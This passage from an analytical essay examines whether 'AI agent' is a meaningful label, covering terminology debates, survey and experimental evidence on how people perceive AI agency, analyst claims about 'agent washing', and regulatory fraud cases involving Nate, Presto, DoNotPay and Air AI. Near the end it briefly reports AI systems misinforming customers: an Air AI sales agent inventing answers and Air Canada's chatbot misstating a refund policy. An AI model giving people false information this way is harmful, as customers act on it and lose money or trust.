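If the architecture is as familiar as LaCroix and colleagues say, the new vocabulary looks like rebranding. Botti (2025), who comes from the older field of agent research, argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is often a buzzword for what researchers already called intelligent agents, and "multiagentic" for multi-agent systems, in which several programs cooperate or compete. A standards body began work in 1996 on how agents from different developers should communicate. Researchers later studied how agents could negotiate and judge whether to trust one another. Botti fears that today's developers will ignore this work and spend years solving the same problems again.

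This complaint is about lost knowledge and doesn't support the claim that the products are scripted. Botti thinks they are agents, and uses a definition that contrasts agents with programs that act in a predefined way. The paper's basic diagram of an agent has a box with a question mark between perception and action. The box can hold any technique for choosing what to do, including a language model. Replacing handwritten rules with a model leaves the diagram unchanged but may greatly change the agent's behavior.

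The older vocabulary was also inconsistent. Bent traces the first indexed use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper on programs called actors, which defined an actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script", so an agent could evidently follow a script at that time. Bent also found two papers at one recent AI conference with "agent" in their titles and almost nothing else in common. One arranged language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while the other trained agents to play games such as hide-and-seek.

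Bent, who considers the term too diluted to be useful, would give each system that meets the minimum requirements a profile of "agenticness" along five dimensions: interaction with its environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity, and coherence over time. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight. By LaCroix and colleagues' standard, this proposal still carries some risk because it gives a family of loaded words another technical sense. But a buyer could learn more from such a profile than from the word "agent" alone, which conveys very little.

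Bender makes a parallel argument about the broader term "artificial intelligence", which, she writes, has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a 1955 funding proposal because they needed a name for a mix of projects and wanted some distance from Norbert Wiener's rival program, cybernetics. People now apply it to software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, transcribes speech, recommends products or generates text. Bender thinks that grouping these together is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests that one flexible thing has learned to do everything, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes.

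Bender's objection is persuasive against the umbrella term, since the success of a protein model is no reason to trust a refund script. It is harder to apply to agents, because "tools in a loop" describes a fairly specific design, and one such loop can translate an email, look up an order and write a short program. The objection would still apply to an advertiser who used "agent" for that loop, the refund script and a thermostat alike.

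In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), Luccioni and LaCroix extend the worry to AI's critics. They argue that "agentic" and "autonomous" merge software, human labor, security rules and hardware into one apparent actor, which hides the people who made the decisions. A protester who warns of AI as a single, increasingly independent force then repeats the picture that companies use to sell it. This is a fair objection to vague alarm, but it has less force against a warning about a particular system with access to a particular bank account.

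### The verbs in official definitions

Governments also use this vocabulary. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) examines how eleven regulatory and industry documents define AI agents. The government of New South Wales, for example, writes that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". A European Commission report describes them as making "judgment calls", and New Zealand's guidance describes them as "designing" their own workflow. The UK's data protection regulator says more cautiously that they mimic some types of reasoning, but Osmond and Jego object to that wording too.

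The eleven documents can't establish how common such language is in government, because they were chosen by hand and include a bank's press release and an academic working paper. The EU's AI Act and the American risk framework contain no separate definition of an agent and refer mostly to inputs, outputs and levels of autonomy.

Osmond and Jego's more useful argument is about how the verbs affect regulation. A regulator who believes that a system decides things will try to supervise its judgment, but an inspector can check only the code, the data access and the permissions that the developer gave it. If an agent reads personal data it does not need, someone gave it access. Their clearest example of language overstating a product is a press release in which the Bank of Singapore credited agentic systems with "intelligent initiative" when it announced a tool that drafts reports on the sources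 of clients' wealth. By their account, the tool does nothing until a member of staff uploads documents.

Yet the replacement definition that Osmond and Jego assembled from six developers' documentation also describes the system as "perceiving context, planning" and adapting its behavior. Such verbs are apparently hard to avoid when defining these products, even for people who set out to avoid them. Osmond and Jego also do not believe that the systems are scripted. They criticize the EU's law because they think that the loop generates "novel, unprogrammed paths" to an objective and that its developer could not foresee those paths.

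They are less consistent about control. They say that an agent's instructions strictly limit its behavior. But when they discuss a proposal for AI that checks its own actions against treaties, they object that asking a model to police itself does not structurally constrain it. The objection is right, and it also applies to the refund desk, where the model can violate a written policy against refunds over fifty dollars but cannot exceed a fifty-dollar cap built into the refund tool.

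### Counting the verbs in the news

If journalists repeated the industry's language unchanged, news reports should often describe AI as thinking and wanting. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 articles on AI published by fifteen English-language outlets between 2022 and 2024. They selected the 1,631 that were mainly about language models and hand-coded 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject.

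Of the articles about language models, 45.5 percent presented the technology as agentic, meaning that it did things. Only 8.8 percent went further and attributed a mind to it, and the coders found none that attributed feelings to it. Few sentences, about 6 percent, explicitly denied that the model had some form of agency. Attributions of mind varied between outlets but not significantly between regions. Some of these attributions were hostile, as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters".

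A study at Iowa State University also suggests this. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who conducted it, were surprised to find that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms, News From The States reports. Even a verb like "learns" did not always imply, in context, that the technology was a person.

These results count against the idea that the press simply amplifies talk of machine minds. They are weaker evidence about the word "agent", because Nguyen and Wischnewski's sample ends just as heavy marketing of agents began, and ChatGPT appears in over four fifths of their articles on language models. The 45.5 percent is also a poor measure of hype, because a sentence can present a program as doing something and still be true, as in "ChatGPT writes essays". Neither study covers product copy, where the incentive to exaggerate is presumably strongest.

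### "The agent decided to cancel the order"

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's warning that a researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". To test whether the name was justified, McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. A program could pass this test, so McDermott was asking for evidence of understanding without ruling it out.

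The proposal has supporters today. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* calls for deliberate rephrasing, which it says might feel awkward at first. LaCroix and colleagues provide a table of literal substitutes that describes an agent as a model in a control loop with memory, tools and a policy for selecting tasks.

Take the sentence "The agent decided to cancel the order." Putting their phrase in place of "the agent" leaves "decided" untouched, so the verb has to go as well. The quickest fix, "The order was cancelled," removes the agent along with everybody who might be responsible. More careful rewrites each keep something different:

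| Wording | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent decided to cancel the order." | Something selected this action over others | What selected it, on what information, and with whose permission |
| "The model's output named the cancellation tool, and the harness ran it." | Which component did what, and where to look in the log | Why the output named that tool |
| "The shop gave the system access to the cancellation tool and required no approval." | Who made the cancellation possible, and who could have prevented it | Why this order and not the next one |
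| "The courier's record said 'lost'. When it says 'delayed', the system sends an apology and leaves the order open." | Which fact made the difference | Who set the system up, and how it works inside |

The second wording also distinguishes between designs that the original describes the same way. An accurate paraphrase for the rule-based script would be "The order matched a cancellation rule that a programmer wrote," but the refund loop may have no such rule. A reader can learn more about whether a system is scripted from either paraphrase than from "decided".

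Only the third wording matters for blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous if a system is said to have "decided" something than if a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed it with known limitations. The agentive verb is therefore harmful here, and a journalist reporting on a wrongly cancelled order should probably drop it.

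The first three wordings don't explain why the system cancelled this order and would have left another alone. Gardner and Baulin (2025) regard the agency of language models as a facade. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, they argue that words like "beliefs" and "planning" add no mathematical or mechanistic detail to a description of the computation. That is true, but a shop manager who hears that the agent decided to cancel can still infer that the outcome depended on the facts of the case, and she can guess what will happen to a similar order tomorrow. Botti defends the vocabulary on these grounds, borrowing Dennett's idea that attributing beliefs and goals to a complex system can help people predict what it will do.

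The fourth wording gives the manager the same information without an agentive verb, but someone has to rerun the case with the courier's record changed before using it. A vendor can write "decided" without running that test. If the test shows that the system cancels the order whatever the courier reports, the manager learns something she couldn't have learned from "decided", and she might start by looking for a rule.

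## Experiments on people: when users see an agent

Experiments confirm one part of the psychological claim about projected agency, which is that people can see agency where there is none. They offer much less support for the idea that people generally do this with AI, or that sellers' language makes them do it. A customer who reads that "the agent decided to cancel the order" may not believe that anything made a decision.

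In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of triangles and a circle, and viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that picked out keywords and turned users' sentences back into questions, and some users credited it with understanding. Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a possible explanation from the psychologist Justin Barrett. Evolution may have left people too ready to detect agents, because mistaking a bush for a predator does little harm but overlooking a real predator can be fatal. We can call these attributions mistaken only because we know what made the shapes move and how ELIZA worked. Heider and Simmel's viewers were partly right, though, because a person had planned the shapes' movements.

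### How much agency people see in AI

When researchers ask people directly, they credit AI with rather little agency, whereas Barrett's argument implies they should credit it with too much. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a preregistered study in which 975 people rated 26 entities. The study defined agency as the capacity to plan and act, as distinct from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. Participants rated the AI systems low to moderate on agency, between inanimate objects and ants.

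This counts against the view that the public believes the marketing. It doesn't rule out projection, because people may rank a chatbot below an ant in a survey and still confide in it. But it suggests that what people project in conversation is not a firm belief about AI in general.

A survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming seems to contradict this. They asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious, make plans, reason or feel emotions. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67 percent saw some possibility that it was conscious. That figure covers everyone who did not rule consciousness out, including any who thought it very unlikely. Consciousness also differs from agency, since a system might plan well without feeling anything.

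According to the University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes*, participants who used ChatGPT more were also more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Perhaps using ChatGPT strengthens the illusion, or perhaps people who already see a mind in it enjoy using it more. If heavy users were also more likely to attribute planning to ChatGPT, it could also be because they have seen it plan.

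People also differ in whether they see ChatGPT as an agent. In an experiment by the sociologists Fabian Anicker and Florian Golo Flaßhoff, only some participants did (reported in a chapter of *AI and Common Sense: Ambitions and Frictions*, edited by Bauer and Schiele, 2024). Participants gave their views in a questionnaire afterwards. Timaite and Castelle take the split as support for their view that agency depends on the observer, but, as with the evidence from grammar, the split would look the same if some of the observers were wrong.

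Differences among the participants could explain the split. In a study summarized in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Spatola and colleagues asked people to judge scenes of humans interacting with robots. Animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects have a spirit, influenced how participants interpreted the robots, but the effect differed by culture. These beliefs made East Asian participants more inclined to attribute thought, but not emotion, to the robots. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed.

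The split could also come from the conversations, since a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, asked it questions that already assumed it was. A user who expects an agent may therefore get more agent-like text than one who expects a search engine. If so, projection changes the output as well as how the user reads it, and it is hard to blame the user's imagination alone.

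### Whether humanlike descriptions raise trust

If humanlike language helps to sell AI, people should trust a product more when its description uses such language. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 people and found that the language made little difference to trust. The team included Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, so it had no obvious motive to reach this result.

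They invented sixteen products in eight pairs of the same kind, such as two drones or two online tools for diagnosing health problems. For each product they wrote a short pitch in a humanlike and a plain version. The humanlike pitches used one of four kinds of language: verbs of thinking, such as "know" and "believe"; verbs of agency, such as "monitor" and "choose"; biological metaphors, such as "neurons"; and verbs of communication, such as "tell". Participants saw all eight pairs, and in each pair one product, picked at random, had the humanlike pitch and the other had the plain one. Participants then chose the product they would trust more for their own use, the one they thought would give better output, or both in turn.

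When judging personal trust, participants chose the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51 percent to 49). If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. Participants also showed no significant preference when judging which product would give better output. With almost 5,000 choices on each question, an average effect of more than a few percentage points would probably have shown up.

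The average hides some variation between products. Inie and colleagues ran two studies and swapped the kinds of language between them, so verbs of agency described vehicles and drones in one study, and recommendation systems and personal assistants in the other. The product results add up as follows:

| Products described with verbs of agency | Question | Chose humanlike wording | Chose plain wording | Share for humanlike wording |
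|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles and drones | Trust for own use | 297 | 331 | 47% |
| Autonomous vehicles and drones | Better output | 315 | 313 | 50% |
| Recommendation systems and personal assistants | Trust for own use | 336 | 275 | 55% |
| Recommendation systems and personal assistants | Better output | 304 | 305 | 50% |

Only the 55 percent is a statistically significant preference. That preference matters here because an AI agent that handles refunds or email has more in common with a personal assistant than with a drone. But humanlike pitches for the same recommendation systems and assistants did about equally well in the other study, where they used verbs of thinking. Something about those products seems to make people receptive to humanlike language in general. A separate group, which judged those products' output, split almost exactly in half.

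Many participants said they chose based on what could go wrong. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". Others distrusted both products and picked the one that seemed less bad. Because the products were fictional, participants could not find out whether they deserved trust. A buyer who spends a month with a real assistant might respond differently to its wording.

Inie and colleagues measured trust, but people can attribute agency to a machine without trusting it more. Believing that a drone chooses where to fly may even make someone trust it less. A null result on trust therefore counts against the idea that humanlike wording wins customers over, but it doesn't show whether the wording makes them see the machine as an agent.

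In *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, Messingschlager and Appel (2023) told participants in two experiments (n = 176 and 381) that an artwork came from either an AI or a human artist. Participants ascribed less agency and less experience to the AI than to the human. Those who ascribed more of either to an artist also tended to like the picture more, so the AI label lowered appreciation indirectly. However, overall appreciation did not differ significantly between the two labels in either experiment.

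A label can therefore change how much agency people see without much changing how they judge the product. Here the label "AI" reduced the agency people attributed, the opposite of what a vendor of AI agents would want, though the comparison was with a human artist. Neither this experiment nor the one by Inie and colleagues compared "agent" with "assistant" or "tool", the labels an advertiser would choose between.

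### Responsibility without agency

Critics who worry about blame often recommend calling these systems tools. Research by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy suggests that this may not be enough. Earlier experiments had found that people judge AI systems that make traffic decisions independently to be as responsible as humans, and see a fully autonomous medical AI as sharing responsibility with the supervising clinician. Longin and colleagues asked whether the same happens when an AI only helps a person detect something, much as an instrument would. The title of PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* indicates that people held such assistants responsible while still regarding them as tools.

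This result is a problem for the theory that agency is a status tied to accountability. The participants granted the assistant some responsibility, which should make it an agent to some degree, but in the same questionnaire they classed it as a tool. A sociologist using the theory would have to decide which answer counts as granting agency.

The finding also does not show that firms escape blame. People can hold an assistant partly responsible without holding its manufacturer any less responsible, because blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. To test whether the word "agent" shifts blame away from the manufacturer, researchers would need to ask participants about the manufacturer and compare answers when the same product is described as an "agent" or a "tool".

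Working alongside a machine may also change how responsible people feel. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people performed a task alone or with a virtual partner called Bobby. With Bobby present, they reported less control and felt less responsible for the outcome. But an indirect measure suggested the opposite. People perceive a shorter interval between an action and its result when they feel they caused the result, and participants perceived a shorter interval with Bobby than alone.

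A clerk who approves refunds alongside an AI agent might likewise report feeling less responsible for them. The shop should probably worry about this whatever it calls the software. But since the indirect measure didn't match the self-reports, the shop would do better to count how many wrong refunds the clerk catches than to ask how responsible she feels.

According to DIID's *Large Language Models as communicative actors*, Anicker's current project, which runs from April 2025 to March 2028, will test whether a language model influences users' attitudes and intentions differently when they regard it as an agent. If its influence is the same either way, the word "agent" matters less than many of its critics think.

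### When seeing an agent is a mistake

The same habit leads people to attribute agency to triangles and to their colleagues, and they are usually right about their colleagues. Showing that people see an agent in a chatbot therefore does not show that they are wrong. Skeptics who cite the ELIZA effect as if it settled the matter still have to show that the chatbot is not an agent.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the comparison with ELIZA fails because the impression of agency quickly disappears when someone keeps talking to ELIZA, but survives a long conversation with a language model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that even consistent performance would not prove that the model has agency, because a better imitation might produce a stronger ELIZA effect. Predictions that can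 fail, like those made using Dennett's intentional stance, are a better test than impressions.

An experiment could use such predictions to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the system. The shop would put its rule-based script and its tool loop behind the same chat window, with the same phrasing, so that neither sounded cleverer. It would tell half of each system's customers that they were using an "AI agent" and the other half that they were using an "automated refund form". After a few ordinary refunds, all the customers would predict what their system would do with an order for two lamps. The experimenter would then run the order and check their predictions against the result.

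If customers expected the script to investigate the order when it carried the "agent" label, the label would be misleading them. If they expected more from the loop than from the script under both labels, they would be noticing a real difference between the systems. They might also expect initiative from both systems under both labels. The habit that Heider and Simmel demonstrated would then explain the expectation, and marketing would explain little of it. Timaite and Castelle could still say that the experiment doesn't measure agency, but it would measure whether customers expect things that the product cannot do.

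None of the experiments above varied both the label and the behavior of a working system. Inie and colleagues changed the words but did not use working products, and Messingschlager and Appel changed only what people believed about the artist.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda* (2026) studied 22 adults who talked with a chatbot called Day for a month. The researchers knew Day's goals and revealed them to the participants afterwards. One participant had said of Day, "It has a mind of its own." The researchers treat agency as something that moves back and forth in a conversation. They counted the move as Day's when it blocked a joke by telling the user to be serious, and counted the banter as shared when Day played along.

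Day had an agenda, so a participant who sensed one was not imagining it. But the chatbot's builders chose its goals, so "a mind of its own" is wrong if it means that Day chose them. A qualitative study of 22 people cannot establish whether they detected this particular agenda or would have sensed one in any chatbot that talked back. The researchers could test this by giving other people a month with a chatbot that has the same name and manner but no goals, then asking them what they thought it wanted.

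## Analysts' counts, surveys and fraud cases

A customer cannot easily tell whether a chat window runs on a script or on a model that calls tools in a loop. Companies choosing software for thousands of employees have the same problem with more money at stake, so many pay research firms to tell them which products are real agents. The most widely repeated figure about false labelling comes from one of those firms. Regulators have produced better evidence about a handful of products, because they can demand a company's internal messages.

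### A count of 130 vendors

In June 2025 Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice about business technology, accused many vendors of agent washing, or renaming existing products "without substantial agentic capabilities". Its examples were AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed routine of clicks and typing. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors offering agentic AI were "real".

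The announcement doesn't list the vendors, give an exact total or state a test that vendors had to pass. If "thousands" means two thousand, about one vendor in fifteen is genuine, and if it means five thousand, about one in forty. The choice of test could matter even more, since a vendor selling the refund workflow would pass under LangChain's definition and fail under Anthropic's. Without the method, nobody outside the firm can check the figure of 130. It is an analyst's informed impression that genuine agent vendors are a small minority, which may well be correct.

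Gartner's figure of 130 was a count of vendors, but the technology news site ITPro then reported it as 130 real agentic products, and PYMNTS's *How to Recognize ‘Agent Washing’ Before AI Leaves You out to Dry* as 130 real systems. One vendor can sell a genuine agent alongside a dozen relabelled chatbots, and a count of vendors gives a startup with no customers the same weight as Microsoft. The figure therefore can't be used to work out what share of the "agents" that companies use is fake.

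The same announcement included an almost equally famous forecast that companies will cancel over 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. That date is more than a year away, so it is wrong to quote the 40 percent as an observed failure rate. Gartner expects companies to cancel because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. A shop could cancel a genuine refund agent for any of these reasons. The announcement also gives no cancellation rate for ordinary software projects to compare with the forecast.

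Its only survey data come from a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19 percent said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42 percent said it had invested conservatively, and 8 percent said it had invested nothing. The other 31 percent were waiting or unsure. These figures may not represent organizations in general, because the attendees chose to attend, several may have worked for the same company, and each decided what "significant" meant. A larger webinar audience would have the same problems. The poll also did not establish whether the products they had invested in were agents, so it supports neither the figure of 130 nor the figure of 40 percent.

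People who cite Gartner against the whole idea of AI agents tend to leave out its other forecasts. It expects agentic AI to make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. It also contrasts agentic AI with "scripted automation bots", so it evidently doesn't think the real products are scripted. Gartner objects to how products are labeled, and to companies using agents where something simpler would do. Its analyst Anushree Verma added that "current models" lacked the maturity to achieve complex business goals autonomously, but she was judging the models of mid-2025.

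Such forecasts will be hard to score because somebody will have to decide which applications count. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that 33 percent of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, according to AppStudio's *Agentwashing*, Gartner predicted that 40 percent would include "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent in 2025. The two forecasts may use different definitions. If whoever scores them goes by the label, agent washing will raise the count and make the forecasts more likely to be judged correct.

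Later in 2025, Gartner argued that the market had too many agentic products and would consolidate, according to ITPro's *The tech industry is becoming swamped with agentic AI solutions*. At a conference in Barcelona in May 2026, Gartner (2026) told supply chain planning managers that hype and agent washing were creating risks for companies under pressure to deliver results. It still advised them to prepare for more advanced agents while starting with proven uses.

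Gartner has a commercial interest in the confusion because it sells advice both to buyers who can't tell the products apart and to vendors who want to stand out. Its June 2025 announcement also advertised a conference. Forrester, for which McPartlin attacked the idea of the AI coworker, is in the same business. Accusing other vendors of agent washing has also become a way to sell agents. OneReach.ai, which sells software for building agents, warns in its article *What AI Agent Washing Looks Like and How to Navigate Past It* that the market is full of "AI agents" that aren't really agents, and it offers a free copy of a 2026 Gartner report on agentic AI on the same page.

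### What companies report about their agents

More large companies report scaling AI agents, which one might not expect if nearly all vendors were selling fakes. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) of the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organizations with revenue of a billion dollars or more, 40 percent said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Scaling here means going beyond experiments and pilots. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent.

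Agents had not spread far within these organizations. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling them in IT, the function where this was most common, and 3 percent in manufacturing.

The survey defined agents as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. This definition is reasonable and close to that of a tool loop. But respondents had to judge their own organization's software by it, and at least 654 of them were top executives, who may know what a vendor calls its product better than how it works. Someone whose company had bought a relabelled chatbot could honestly answer yes. The 40 percent is therefore the share of respondents at large organizations who believe their organization is scaling agents. If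 Gartner is right about the vendors, some of these respondents are probably mistaken, though large organizations may also buy from the better vendors or build agents themselves.

Another survey answer depends less on the label. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32 percent of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with agentic coding tools. A manager who makes that decision has a strong reason to care whether the tools work. But the decision doesn't show how independently they work, because a programmer may have directed them at every step.

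Skeptics are more likely to quote the survey's figure on earnings. Only 37 percent of respondents said that AI had contributed anything to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025. This figure covers every use of AI, including chatbots. 47 percent of respondents were scaling chatbots, compared with about 20 percent for agents. The figure is also a share of organizations, so it would not rise if a company that already had gains in 2025 had since doubled them.

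Even a separate earnings figure for agents would be weak evidence of their autonomy. The shop's rule-based refund script makes no choices, yet it might save a lot of money. The tool loop might investigate every broken lamp ingeniously, but cost several times as much to run and refund customers who would have been happy with a replacement. The shop would then earn more from the script, even though the script's behavior is less open-ended.

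Greater independence can also directly increase costs, because a tool loop runs the model again after every step. Michael Chui, one of the survey's authors, says the price of a token (a small unit of text that models process) has fallen, but token use has grown even faster. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

Tinkoff and colleagues put more weight on how companies organize their work. They compared most respondents with "high performers", who attributed at least 5 percent of earnings to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions. These results don't prove that agents are real, any more than low returns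 prove that they are fake. There were only 92 high performers, and a well-run company might both earn more and adopt agents sooner.

McKinsey sells help with reorganizing companies, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. It also has an interest in the flat earnings figure, since a company that has bought AI without profiting from it is a likely client. In the 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. That gap is a reason to treat predictions about cancelled projects with similar caution.

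### People doing the software's work

None of these surveys involved examining how a product works internally. Regulators sometimes do this. Their complaints contain only one side's allegations, while a settled order can include the agency's findings, though the company often settles without admitting they are true. None of the US accounts below comes from a trial verdict.

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to let people buy from any online store with a single tap. The app was supposed to choose the right size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the purchase. A vendor would probably call it a shopping agent today. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued Saniger. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he pitched Nate as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere",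 while contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

The SEC alleges that Saniger also deceived investors who tried the app. One investor's employee made a successful test purchase and believed afterward that the app worked as Saniger had described. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those orders quickly. Nate's internal automation figures would have shown investors that people were completing the orders, which they could not have learned from any number of successful demonstrations.

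In the autumn of 2021 Nate began to automate a significant share of orders with bots. The SEC considers these much less advanced than the AI Saniger had promised, because they worked only on websites they had been trained on. Saniger had made the same criticism of bots in his own pitch, saying they crash whenever a store adds a product or changes its design. The difference between brittle and more flexible automation therefore mattered commercially well before the current argument about agents. In 2022 sources told reporters that Nate had handled between 60 and 100 percent of its 2021 transactions manually, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*. This fits the allegation that Nate had almost no automation before the bots.

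Federal prosecutors charged Saniger at the same time with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he hid the automation rate from most employees and called it a trade secret. The office also states that he had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it could never complete purchases consistently. The charges are accusations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless prosecutors prove them. Nate closed in January 2023. The SEC says the company raised over $42 million and alleges that investors lost substantially all of it.

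The case against Presto Automation went further because it ended in findings. Presto sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the system eliminated "human order taking". The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) states that in the original version of Presto's own technology, speech recognition turned the driver's words into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India entered the order from that text, and software read a confirmation back to the driver.

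| Product and date | What the company told investors | What workers did | Standing of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, February 2020 | Automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time | Completed virtually all orders | Alleged by the SEC |
| Nate, June 2021 | Neural networks dealt with websites as consumers do | Completed nearly all orders; an employee put the automation rate at "essentially zero" | Alleged by the SEC |
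| Presto, original version, January 2023 | "Non-intervention" rate above 95 percent | Entered every order | Found by the SEC; Presto neither admitted nor denied it |
| Presto, newer version, June to December 2023 | Over 70 percent of orders needed a human (November 2023, after the investigation had begun) | Entered about 70 percent of orders | Found by the SEC; Presto neither admitted nor denied it |

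Presto could report a rate above 95 percent because it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If a worker abroad typed in the whole order, Presto recorded no intervention. Some executives saw the problem, and in October 2022 one warned colleagues not to use the phrase "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising, "which isn't true". Presto explained the narrower meaning in public filings only after it learned of the investigation. This resembles glosslighting, though the word at issue was "automated", not "agent". Even by the narrow definition, Presto's average rate was 85 percent by December 2023.

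Presto's filings make this case unusually strong. The company settled without admitting the SEC's findings, but it had already disclosed in December 2023 that, at most locations using its own technology, every order needed a human. At the same time, the newer version was completing roughly three in ten orders without a worker entering them, so a buyer who read only about the original version would have underestimated the newer one.

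In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating rules against misleading investors. It imposed no civil penalty, according to the agency's summary of the case. The main fraud provision in the order requires only negligence, so the order does not establish that Presto intended to deceive anyone.

Both companies made these claims before the marketing wave that began at the end of 2024, and neither case involved a language model calling tools in a loop. The cases show that sellers have passed off human work as autonomous software and that outsiders can fail to notice for years, but they aren't evidence of whether today's tool-calling loops follow scripts.

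### A robot lawyer and a tireless sales force

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has challenged companies' claims about what AI can do for customers. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, or hired attorneys to check the quality of its legal features.

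DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. The settlement also bars DoNotPay from claiming, without evidence, that it can replace a professional. The FTC finalized the order in January 2025.

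This dispute was about competence, since the term "robot lawyer" was misleading about the service's ability to do a lawyer's work. A chatbot could draft a lawsuit badly without any human help, so the missing tests are weak evidence about how autonomous the service was.

The Air AI case is more relevant to the dispute about agents because the company used the word itself. It sold small businesses a "conversational AI" whose agents were supposed to replace their sales representatives. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes advertising claims that the product could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes with perfect recall, "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications", and do a full-time job without training or management.

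The FTC alleged that the product often could not place a call, schedule an appointment or take down an email address, and that it worked at all only if buyers wrote an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. If this is true, it is a clear case of agent washing, because customers paid for an agent but had to write its script themselves.

However, one buyer who spent months preparing an agent to answer questions about floor plans for a building company found that it did not follow its script. When a caller asked something he had not covered, it made up an answer, which a program that only follows prewritten steps cannot do. At least in his case, the script was apparently necessary because the software improvised badly. The allegation therefore supports the claim that Air AI's product was falsely labelled, but counts slightly against the claim that such products merely carry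 out what someone wrote.

Most of the FTC's complaint against Air AI and its owners has little to do with agents. It alleges that they took about 19 million dollars from customers, largely through false promises about earnings and refund guarantees that they rarely honored. The FTC announced a settlement with them on March 24, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The proposed order sets a judgment of 18 million dollars but suspends all but 50,000 dollars of it because they cannot pay the full amount. It would also ban them from selling business opportunities or making false claims about any product. The FTC lists no ban on selling AI agents, and the order becomes binding only once a judge signs it.

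### An airline and its chatbot

Unlike these US cases about sellers' claims for their software, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerns whom a customer can hold responsible for a software error. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

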